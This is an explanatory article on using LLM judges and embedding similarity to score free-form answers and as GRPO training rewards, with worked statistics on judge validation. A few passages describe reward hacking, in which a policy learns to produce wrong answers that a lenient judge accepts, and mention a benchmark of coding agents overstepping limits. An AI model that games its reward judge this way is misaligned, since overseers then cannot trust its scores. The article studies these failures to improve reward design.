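# LLM judges and embedding similarity as measures of answer quality and as training rewards

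## Two ways to score an answer, and how a score becomes a reward

A program can check a multiple-choice letter or a final number, but a language model's free-form answers, such as explanations, medical advice, summaries and proofs, have no single correct wording to compare them with. Developers therefore use automatic scorers, and two kinds are common. Embedding similarity turns the answer and a reference answer (one already accepted as good) into vectors and measures how close the vectors are. An LLM judge is a second language model instructed to grade the answer. Developers use both to evaluate finished models and, increasingly, as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the score determines how a model's parameters change.

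A question with a settled answer shows how the scorers differ. Who wrote *The Origin of Species*? Let the reference answer be "Charles Darwin wrote The Origin of Species and published it in 1859", and let a model offer three candidates:

- a paraphrase: "The author was Charles Darwin; the book came out in 1859."
- a fluent answer with one wrong fact: "Alfred Wallace wrote The Origin of Species and published it in 1859."
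- a correct answer by another route: "The naturalist from the second voyage of HMS Beagle, who went on to write The Descent of Man."

A reader who knows the subject accepts the paraphrase and the Beagle answer and rejects the Wallace answer.

### Similarity to a reference answer

An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred of them, that a neural network called an encoder computes from a text. Training arranges these vectors so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The standard measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

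cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides out the lengths of the vectors, so that only direction counts, and the result lies between −1 and 1. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) made this practical for whole sentences. The earlier BERT network had to process each pair of sentences together, so finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences took about 65 hours. Sentence-BERT embeds each sentence once, which cuts the time to about five seconds. *SemScore* (2024) grades a model's answer by embedding it and the target answer separately and reporting the cosine as the score.

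Contradictory sentences rarely get a negative cosine in practice, although *SemScore* interprets a negative value as opposite meaning and a value near 1 as similar meaning. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) had a language model replace the key fact in each of 1,000 correct answers with a plausible wrong one, leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. One of their pairs is the Darwin and Wallace example. The average cosine between the true and false versions was 0.91. They also paired correct full sentences with the bare strings that datasets often store as references, such as "Paris", and the average cosine for those pairs was 0.362. A scorer built on this encoder would rate the Wallace answer very highly, and would most likely rate the Beagle answer lower because it shares hardly a word with the reference.

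The encoder condenses the whole text into one vector, and nearly all the words in these sentences describe the topic, while only two name the author. Many similarity scorers also don't use the question. The *Embedding Similarity Evaluator* in LlamaIndex, a software library for building applications on language models, compares only the answer and the reference. In its own demonstration, "The sky is yellow" scores 0.918 against "The sky is blue" and passes, and the documentation warns that the score mainly captures relevancy. Retraining helps somewhat. When Hoche and colleagues trained their encoder on right and wrong answers and included the question in the input, the average score for the altered facts fell to 0.45 and the average for the bare references rose to 0.574.

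A raw cosine also has no fixed meaning. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, ran six common encoders over sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The encoders ordered the pairs about equally well, but pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76, on a scale from 0 to 1, under one encoder and 0.19 under another. This is because each encoder's vectors are concentrated in a different narrow cone. A pass mark of 0.8 accepted between 17.5% and 84.5% of the pairs, depending on the encoder. Tacheny fits a rising curve for each encoder to convert its cosines to the human scale. This fixes the pass mark but doesn't help with the Wallace answer, because a rising curve never changes the order of two scores.

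### A language model as judge

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic forms of LLM judging. In single-answer grading, the judge receives a question and one answer and returns a score. In pairwise comparison, it receives a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons for eight answers and 2,016 for 64. Single-answer grading needs only one judgment per answer, but it may miss small differences, and Zheng and colleagues expected its scores to shift more than comparison results when the judge model changes.

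Either form can include a reference answer in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten maths questions, judging each twice with the order of the answers swapped. GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases with the plain prompt, in 6 with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 3 with a reference solution. In at least one case, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked it separately, but the answer it was grading misled it. The test covered only 20 cases and used a 2023 model, so it is better as a demonstration that references can help than as an estimate of how much. The Darwin example shows why they help. Without a reference, the judge has to know who wrote the book, but with one it only has to notice that two names differ. Hoche and colleagues narrow the task in this way by instructing their judge to decide only whether an answer matches the reference,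 not whether it thinks the answer is right. The Beagle answer still requires outside knowledge, because the judge must connect that naturalist with Darwin.

A rubric lists weighted criteria, and the judge decides whether the answer meets each one. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the score by adding the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and dividing by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric for the Darwin question gives 3 points for identifying Darwin, 1 for the year, and −2 for crediting somebody else. The positive weights add up to 4, so the paraphrase scores 4/4 = 1, the Beagle answer 3/4 = 0.75, and the Wallace answer (1 − 2)/4 = −0.25.

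Whoever chose those weights also decided what "answer quality" means. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, had GPT-4 consider factuality, relevance, clarity and organisation, conciseness, and completeness, and combine them into one score from 1 to 5. The Wallace answer does well on everything except factuality. The Beagle answer is correct but omits the year and is hard to read. Human preference is another measure again, since a person who does not know the subject could easily prefer the Wallace answer. A scorer may track one of these qualities closely and miss another, so its measured agreement with people applies only to what those people rated.

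### How GRPO turns scores into updates

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the language model being trained. It samples its answers, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different tries. A scorer gives each answer a number, called the reward. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less probable. The policy writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. If there is a reference answer, only the scorer receives it, and it influences the policy only through the reward.

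A number on its own does not settle whether to push an answer up or down. A reward of 0.7 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one, so the optimiser needs a baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, trains an additional network for this purpose, typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without that network and takes the baseline from the policy's other answers to the same prompt:

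1. The policy samples a group of answers to one prompt.
2. The scorer gives each answer a reward, r.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward from r and divides by the group's standard deviation (SD). The result is the answer's advantage: A = (r − mean) / SD.
4. The optimiser raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage.

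Training limits how much weight any one change can carry and penalizes the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself, which keeps the updates moderate. *DeepSeekMath* sampled a group of 64 answers per question, while Zhang and colleagues sampled eight and Li and colleagues sampled four.

Take a group of eight in which one answer earns a reward of 1 and the other seven earn 0. The mean is 0.125 and the sample standard deviation is 0.354. The rewarded answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.354, or about 2.47, and each of the others gets about −0.35. These figures divide the squared deviations by seven before taking the root. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, divide by eight, which makes the top advantage 2.65, and *OR Else* (2026) names this convention among the things that affect the estimate. With the sample standard deviation,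 groups of eight work out as follows:

| Rewarded answers in the group | Advantage of a rewarded answer | Advantage of an unrewarded answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

The rarer a reward is, the more strongly training reinforces each answer that earned it. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that a correct answer reached by chance therefore gets a large advantage, even though there is no sound reasoning behind it to reinforce.

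When all eight rewards are equal, each equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The group then provides no learning signal, whether all eight answers are right or all are wrong. Bay and Yearick prove more generally that, for rewards of 0 and 1, the update from one prompt contrasts the average rewarded answer with the average unrewarded one, and the group's standard deviation sets the strength of that contrast. By their convention, the standard deviation is 0.33 for one success in eight, 0.5 for four, and zero for a unanimous group. A lone success therefore gets a large weight within a modest update. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems with measured solve rates, they estimate that 44% of groups of eight carry no signal.

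Some practitioners don't divide by the standard deviation. The division enlarges the advantages on prompts where the answers nearly all succeed or nearly all fail, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats as a bias. But without it, prompts with only a few correct answers count for less, and those may be worth learning from. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a widely used training library, describes a setting that turns the division off.

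Adding a constant to every reward in the group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged, so an encoder whose scores fall in a narrow band is no great problem for GRPO. But with a continuous score such as a cosine, the division also magnifies small differences, which may reflect only word choice. If seven answers have a cosine of 0.90 and one has 0.91, their advantages are the same as in the group with a single right answer, −0.35 and 2.47, provided the constant in the denominator is much smaller than the spread.

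Subtracting the mean also removes the part of the score that reflects the prompt as a whole. A judge can agree well with people across a test set largely because it gives low scores on hard prompts and high scores on easy ones, and still be poor at distinguishing between eight answers to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) makes this point about using a fixed judge to pick the best of several answers. The study involved no training and extends the point to reinforcement learning only by analogy. The analogy seems sound for GRPO, where only score differences within a group affect the policy.

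### Measuring with a score and optimising it

The scorer performs the same operation in evaluation and in training, but its scores affect what the model writes only in training. Each training update makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that scored highly by mistake, so the scorer is increasingly applied to answers selected for the scores it gives them.

Accepting 2% of wrong answers would be a respectable error rate for a judge on a fixed test set. In a GRPO loop, when the policy cannot yet solve a prompt and all eight answers are wrong, such a judge accepts at least one of them about 15% of the time if its errors are independent. Nearly always it accepts exactly one, and that wrong answer receives an advantage of 2.47. With a perfect judge, the same group would contribute nothing. The 2% rate is also likely to rise if the accepted answers have something in common, because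 the policy will then write more answers like them. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) gives an example from a study of reward hacking (raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure). At training step 57, a small policy gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31, and the judge that supplied its reward accepted the answer.

A judge's accuracy on fixed answers is therefore an uncertain guide to its value as a reward. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judges trained to reason before their verdict with judges trained to give the verdict alone. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed validation data at all the sizes studied, but the verdict-only judges often trained better policies. That study used online preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers, rather than GRPO. Zhang and colleagues, who did use GRPO, found that scores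 from 0 to 10 trained a better policy than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, although the scores were not consistently more accurate. This is weak evidence that the finer scale is better, but it suggests that a judge's value as a reward depends on more than its accuracy.

Using several judges reduces the gain from exploiting any one of them, but the judges may all favour length or familiar phrasing. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that repeated optimisation against the same panel can expose the judges' shared blind spots, so it recommends checking a panel on task quality as well as on how much its judges agree.

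## Testing a score against human ratings

Checking how well a scorer judges task quality requires human labels. The developer collects answers from the model that the scorer will grade, has at least two people label each answer, and measures how closely they agree. The developer then compares the scorer's grades with the human labels, using only answers that were not used to tune the scorer.

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested scores against human ratings on a fairly large scale. Four language models answered questions from six datasets, and three people compared each of 1,994 answers with a reference answer. They gave 1 for an answer that fully addressed the question, 0.5 for partial coverage, and 0 for a failure or a factual conflict. Annotators had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot of 350 tasks before starting the main set. The average Cohen's kappa between two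 annotators was 0.801, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Disagreement between people limits what the comparison can show. Suppose two annotators each mislabel 10% of answers independently. They agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of answers. A judge that never makes a mistake agrees with either annotator on 90%, and a judge can only exceed that by repeating the annotator's mistakes. Human agreement is therefore only a loose ceiling. A good judge can exceed 82%, as a few judges in the study by Han and colleagues slightly exceeded 0.801, but not by much. Adding a third annotator and using the majority label raises the ceiling, because if all three err independently, the majority is wrong on only 2.8% of answers. The gain is smaller when the question is ambiguous, because people then tend to make the same mistake.

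### Accuracy, kappa and error rates

The simplest statistic is accuracy, the share of answers on which the judge's verdict matches the label. Accuracy can be high even if the judge doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. If 90% of the answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer has 90% accuracy.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

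Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement we would expect if the judge and the person each gave verdicts at random, at their own usual rates. In the example, the person accepts 90% of answers and the judge accepts 100%, so p_e = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is zero.

Two error rates describe the judge more directly. The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Both are 100% for the judge that accepts everything. Neither rate changes just because the test set contains more correct answers, whereas kappa does. For a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, the figures work out as follows:

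| Correct answers in the test set | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.59 |
| 98% | 90% | 0.24 |

The judge is equally good in all three rows, so kappas from test sets with different mixes are not comparable. Verbal grades for kappa don't help much either, because 0.7 counts as "substantial" on the scale that Han and colleagues use but "moderate" in *AdversaBench* (2026), a benchmark of adversarial prompts.

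Kappa is especially hard to interpret when one label is rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their limits, compared Gemini-3-Flash's verdicts with human annotations. Kappa was 0.85 for violations involving file reading, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two kinds of violation that hardly ever occurred. The paper attributes the negative values mainly to this rarity, which the arithmetic only partly supports. If a person and a judge each flag two cases in 100, and flag different ones, they agree on 96 cases. They would be expected to agree on 96.08 by chance, so kappa is −0.02. But the judge has also missed every violation the person found. Two violations are too few to test the judge on, even if raw agreement is high.

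*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out for this reason. Its validation sets are deliberately lopsided, and in one of them the annotators initially agreed on 49 of 50 items. It reports raw agreement and two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which assume less agreement by chance. For two labels, PABAK is 2p_o − 1. Both alternatives are reasonable for describing annotators who plainly agree, but they are risky for validating a judge. The judge that accepts everything gets a PABAK of 0.80 and an AC1 of about 0.89, the kind of inflated score that kappa was meant to prevent.

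How ties are counted can matter as much as the choice of statistic. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, where people compare pairs of answers, and report that a raw agreement of 85% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Most of the gap probably comes from ties, since their raw agreement leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three possible verdicts, but 85% agreement with that chance level gives a kappa of 0.78.

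Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for combining the two error rates instead. Youden's J is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, and balanced accuracy, (J + 1)/2, puts the same information on a scale where 0.5 is chance. In one of their cases, two judges screened 1,000 answers, of which 83 were violations:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations accepted, of 83 | 20 (24%) | 36 (43%) |
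| Acceptable answers accepted, of 917 | 784 (85%) | 848 (92%) |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Judge B has the higher accuracy because most answers in the set are acceptable, although it lets through nearly twice as many violations. J also determines how much of the true difference between two models appears in their measured pass rates. If the true pass rates differ by 10 points, the measured rates will differ by about 6.1 points under judge A and 4.9 under judge B. In simulations, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking five models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the judge with the highest accuracy.

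J gives the false-positive and false-negative rates equal weight, which may not suit a reward. The false-positive rate matters more on prompts that the policy can rarely solve, so it's safer to report both rates than J alone.

### Statistics for graded scores

Turning a cosine or a score from 0 to 10 into a decision to accept or reject an answer requires a pass mark, and the error rates depend on which one is chosen. AUC doesn't require a pass mark. It is the probability that the scorer ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, counting ties as half. A scorer that gives every answer the same score has an AUC of 0.5, and for a judge that only accepts or rejects, AUC equals balanced accuracy. However, AUC doesn't show how well a scorer performs at a particular pass mark. A scorer can have a high AUC and still give a few wrong answers the highest scores, so even a strict pass mark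 would accept them. When a pass mark is needed, Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the one with the highest J, using labels separate from those used for the final test.

If the human labels are grades too, the usual statistic is a correlation. Pearson correlation measures how closely a plot of the scores against the human grades fits a straight line. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Han and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical judge that scores every answer about 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 with human grades but a kappa of only 0.45. Such an offset matters if there is a fixed pass mark, but not in GRPO. Pearson correlation is also sensitive to outliers, and one answer that everybody recognises as terrible can raise it considerably.

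Spearman correlation replaces the scores and the grades with their ranks and computes the Pearson correlation of those ranks. This reduces the influence of outliers and allows for a curved relationship, such as a cosine similarity that rises quickly and then flattens. But it ignores the size of the differences, so swapping two almost equal answers can lower the correlation as much as swapping a good one with a bad one.

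### Order within a question

People usually compute correlations and AUC over all answers to all questions at once, which is a weakness that matters for training. In the following example, two questions have three answers each. The last two columns show the advantages that GRPO would calculate from the human scores and from the automatic ones.

| Answer | Human score | Automatic score | Advantage from human score | Advantage from automatic score |
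|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 9 | 0.80 | +1 | −1 |
| A2 | 8 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | 7 | 0.84 | −1 | +1 |
| B1 | 3 | 0.40 | +1 | −1 |
| B2 | 2 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| B3 | 1 | 0.44 | −1 | +1 |

Over all six answers, the Pearson correlation is +0.94. If answers with a human score of 7 or higher count as correct, the AUC is 1. Within each question, however, the correlation is −1. The scorer rates the answers to question A above those to question B, as the human raters do, but it orders the answers to each question exactly backwards. Training on this score with GRPO would therefore make the worst answer to each question more likely and the best one less likely. The Spearman correlation over all six answers is lower, at 0.54, but doesn't reveal the reversal either.

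In translation research, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, introduced "sentinel" metrics to test how researchers validate automatic scorers. One type uses only the source text and not the translation it is supposed to score. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, report results for this sentinel on English-to-German translations from a 2024 competition. Its pooled correlation with expert ratings was 0.262, higher than the 0.201 of BERTScore, which compares embeddings of the translation and a reference. The sentinel had learned to predict which texts are harder to translate. It gave all translations of the same text the same score, so its correlation within each source text was zero, and as a GRPO reward it would give every translation an advantage of zero.

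LLM judges show a milder version of the same gap. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference labels was 0.47 across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The judge used only about 20 distinct scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied about 67% of the time. The labels were scores stored with the dataset, which the paper treats as a proxy for quality, so the exact figures depend on how good that proxy is.

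When the same study added answers from a deliberately unhelpful model, the pooled correlation rose to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating the close answers. Test answers should therefore come from the model that the scorer will grade. A small pilot drew every answer from one model, which is the closest match to a GRPO group. Its pooled correlation was 0.70, but selecting answers by the judge's score achieved only 2.2% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have brought. The pilot had only 24 prompts and a language model supplied its labels, so the result suggests a risk but doesn't reliably measure its size.

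The obvious remedy is to calculate a correlation for each question and average the results, which *Ties Matter* (2023) calls grouping by item. These correlations are noisy when a question has few answers, and undefined when all its labels are equal. A trivial slip in one answer can also become an extreme outlier when the others are perfect. Dilanni and Deutsch instead calculate a single correlation from the score differences between answers to the same question, pooled over all questions. For the six answers above, this correctly gives −1. The method gives large differences in quality more weight than small ones, but one extreme score can still distort the result.

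### Ranking systems and ranking answers

Grouping also matters for comparing models, which translation researchers call systems. A system-level test averages each system's scores over many questions and checks whether those averages follow the average human ratings. A scorer can pass this test even if it is poor at judging individual answers. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) gives the example of BLEU, an older score that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation. For translation into English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was above 0.9 across systems but below 0.5 across individual translations.

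Averaging explains much of the difference. Suppose system X answers every question better than system Y, but the scorer scores X's answer higher only 55% of the time, slightly better than chance, with independent errors. Over 1,000 questions, it will score X higher on about 550, with a standard deviation of about 16, so it will rank the two systems correctly about 99.9% of the time.

A consistent bias doesn't average out over more questions. If the scorer overrates system Y because of its style, more questions will only make the wrong ranking look more certain. A high system-level correlation doesn't always mean the scorer is good either, since a single outlying system can distort it, as *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) notes. A scorer might get a high correlation by putting one very bad system last, even if it can't order the rest.

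A scorer may also be too noisy to serve as the training reward but still good enough to show that a later version of the policy is better than an earlier one, because that comparison averages over many prompts.

### Held-out answers and sample size

Developers tune a judge whenever they revise its prompt, adjust its pass mark or pick it from several candidates, and each choice fits the judge a little more closely to the labels they have looked at. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a judge that rated code quality on a five-point scale. An automated loop compared the judge's ratings with reference scores, revised the prompt and tried again. A prompt tuned on 15 directories reached 80% exact agreement with human ratings, but 51.9% on the full suite of 54 repositories.

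Those percentages correspond to 12 matches out of 15 and 28 out of 54. If the 15 directories are part of the 54, as the description of the suite suggests, and the judge rated them the same way both times, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Overfitting probably explains the drop, but the source of the labels also changed. Senior engineers scored only 15 directories, and a model tuned to within an average of 0.3 points of their scores labelled the other 39, so the experiment did not measure agreement with people on unseen code. Each figure also comes from a single run, and 51.9% is somewhat optimistic because it was the best result from six rounds of prompt revision on the full suite.

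For a different set of tasks, Wahi fixed the held-out cases at the start and kept them out of the optimisation loop. In one suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 tuning cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases, which suggests that the improvement was real. Most of the other suites had only four to eight held-out cases, so a single case moved the result by 12 to 25 points.

A simple formula gives the number of labels needed. For an agreement rate p measured on n independent answers, a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) to either side. For an expected agreement of 80% and a margin of five points:

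n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

With 15 answers the margin is about 20 points. Halving the five-point margin takes four times as many labels, nearly 1,000.

The 246 labelled answers must all count towards the rate being measured. Only wrong answers count towards the false-positive rate, so if 90% of the model's answers are correct, measuring a false-positive rate near 20% with the same precision takes about 2,460 labelled answers. Harder questions reduce the number of labels needed because the model gets more of them wrong, but its errors may differ from those on the original questions.

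Correlations also need confidence intervals, because published ones are often less certain than they appear. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers validated a range of automatic scorers. The studies used different tasks, datasets and correlation measures, which makes their results hard to compare. The paper also cites a 2021 study of summarisation that found wide confidence intervals for the correlations between automatic scores and human judgments.

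Answers to the same question are not independent, since a judge that misunderstands the question may misgrade all of them. Labels on eight answers to each of 31 questions can therefore carry much less information than labels on answers to 248 different questions. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* accounts for this with a bootstrap that draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to each, and recalculates the statistic, repeating this 1,000 times to see how much the result varies. If the scorer will become a reward, the test also has to measure how it orders answers to the same question, which takes at least two answers per question. A fixed labelling budget then usually gives more information when spent on many questions with a few answers each.

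## How reliable LLM judges are

When they only have to check an answer against a reference, the best LLM judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. They usually do somewhat worse when applying a rubric, and much worse when they have no reference and must judge answers to factual questions they could not have answered themselves. Features unrelated to correctness, such as the order of two answers or their tone, can also change a verdict, although some of these effects are much smaller in 2026 judges than in 2024 judges.

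### Agreement by type of task

Automatic scoring of short answers used to rely on matching words. Exact match requires an answer to be identical to the reference, while F1 measures how many words the two share. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Ho, Boudin et al., 2025) compared both with LLM judges on extractive question answering, where the answer is usually a few words from a given passage. Eight models answered questions from four datasets, and people labelled 1,288 of the answers as correct or incorrect. The average correlation with the human labels was 0.85 for Qwen 2.5 72B, the best of three judges, compared with 0.40 for F1 and 0.22 for exact match. In one example, the reference is "EPA" and the model answers "Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)". Exact match rejects it and F1 gives it 0.4, but the judge accepts it.

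Part of the gap arises because exact match works poorly for models that answer in full sentences. On one dataset, Mistral 7B scored 1.2% by exact match and 57.9% according to the judge. The judge saw the reference and the passage, so the 0.85 correlation doesn't apply to judging without them. The correlation ranged from 0.72 to 0.95 depending on which model had written the answers, another reason to test a judge on answers from the model it will grade. Only one person labelled each answer, so the judge's correlation can't be compared with agreement between people.

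Han and colleagues did have such a figure, a kappa of 0.801 between people, and asked whether a judge's kappa falls within the human range. They tested 54 judges, again with a reference answer. For each judge, they formed a group of four raters (the judge and three people), calculated kappa for every pair, and converted the judge's average kappa to a z-score:

z = (κ_judge − μ_human) / σ_human

Here μ_human and σ_human are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between people. A judge counts as human-like if z is between −1 and 1, and as super-consistent if z is above 1. Of the 36 judges whose scores correlated with the human average at 0.80 or higher, 23 were human-like and 4 were super-consistent. Mixtral 8x22B had the highest kappa, 0.813. GPT-4.1 (0.792) and Claude Sonnet 4 (0.768) were both human-like.

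The kappas are more informative than these labels. Three people form only three pairs, so the standard deviation comes from three numbers. The number of judges that pass also depends on the cut-off, with 18 passing at 0.5 and 33 at 1.96. The published z-scores cross zero at a kappa of about 0.78 rather than 0.801, apparently because the human average varies with the judge in the group. The paper acknowledges that a super-consistent judge isn't necessarily better than a person, since it may be oversimplifying difficult cases.

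Newer judges reach similar or higher agreement on comparable tasks. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol graded answers from four frontier models on a three-way scale. It matched human labels on 90% to 93% of answers, with kappas from 0.815 to 0.877, and ranked the four models in the same order as people did. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), the judge graded short factual answers and was given the correct ones for reference. Its agreement with a human annotator was 98.0% on questions with one correct answer and 99.3% on questions with several.

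Near-perfect agreement can still mislead when the sample is small or dominated by one label. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), which tests answers about the EU AI Act, a reviewer agreed with the judge in all 50 sampled cases, but the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 6%. When the judge graded each case three times, its verdicts were inconsistent on two of the 50. With the minority verdicts on those two, agreement would have been 96%. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) checked whether a judge could identify faithful descriptions in 105 responses from models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The judge called every response faithful, which matched the human labels on 102 of them but missed all three inaccurate ones, so its kappa was zero.

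Rubrics and detailed categories leave more room for disagreement. *BLUEX v2* (2026) had a judge and two people apply the same yes-or-no criteria to open-ended answers from Brazilian university entrance exams. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had a judge and people decide whether a model's response broke a given rule. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) sorted responses to users who disagreed with the model, including a four-way choice about what happened to the model's original claim. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared answers to legal questions with official answers. Its kappa between judge and people in the table below is calculated from the paper's reported percentages.

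| Task | Kappa, judge and people | Kappa, between people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers checked against a reference (Han and colleagues) | 0.81 at best | 0.80 |
| Legal answers checked against official ones (*Beyond Case Law*) | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Rule violations (*EUDAIMONIA*) | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Exam answers, by criterion (*BLUEX v2*) | 0.64 to 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Outcome of a claim, four categories (*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*) | 0.52 | 0.54 |

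The studies used different judges and mixes of labels, so the gap between judge-human and human-human agreement within a row means more than the differences between rows. Even when this gap is small, the judge can make many errors. On the four-way choice in the last row, the judge's kappa was almost as high as that between people, but when both people agreed on a label, the judge chose it only 44.9% of the time. It therefore missed many cases that people found clear, not just ambiguous ones. The figure rose to 85.2% after the study merged the four categories into two.

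People's ratings on a scale vary similarly. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two people and GPT-4.1 rated 100 responses from 1 to 5. GPT-4.1 gave the same rating as one person on 80% of responses and as the other on 62%, while the two people matched each other on 56%. Each pair was within one point on at least 95% of responses.

Judges also differ in the direction of their errors. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* was strict. It accepted about 3% of wrong answers but rejected 15% of correct ones, often because they were less specific than the official answer. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro rated fluency on average 0.50 and 0.72 points lower than people did. The judge in *BLUEX v2* was lenient, and most of its errors came from marking criteria as met when people did not. The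 paper considers leniency preferable to strictness in a benchmark that ranks models. In a training reward, however, leniency is worse than strictness on prompts that the policy can rarely solve.

MT-Bench, the 2023 benchmark on which Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4, no longer separates strong judges from weak ones. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges released between April 2024 and March 2026, which agreed with people on 79% to 85% of MT-Bench pairs, not counting human ties. The judges' kappas ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51. On JudgeBench, whose labels reflect objective correctness rather than preference, the same judges' kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. GPT-4o scored 0.31 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.88, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth place on MT-Bench to twentieth. Good agreement with people's preferences is therefore weak evidence that a judge can recognise a correct answer.

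### Questions that the judge cannot answer

A judge without a reference answer is likely to accept a mistake it would have made itself. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels* by checking which questions each judge could answer.

Finance professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and corrected their reference answers. Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Three people labelled each response, and any error made the whole response incorrect. The researchers removed the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict, then compared the remaining labels with the verdicts of five LLM judges. Each judge saw either no reference, its own answer as a reference, or an answer written by a person.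 The table shows kappa between the human labels and the verdicts of three of the judges when they graded one response at a time.

| Judge | Did it answer the question correctly itself? | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
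| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

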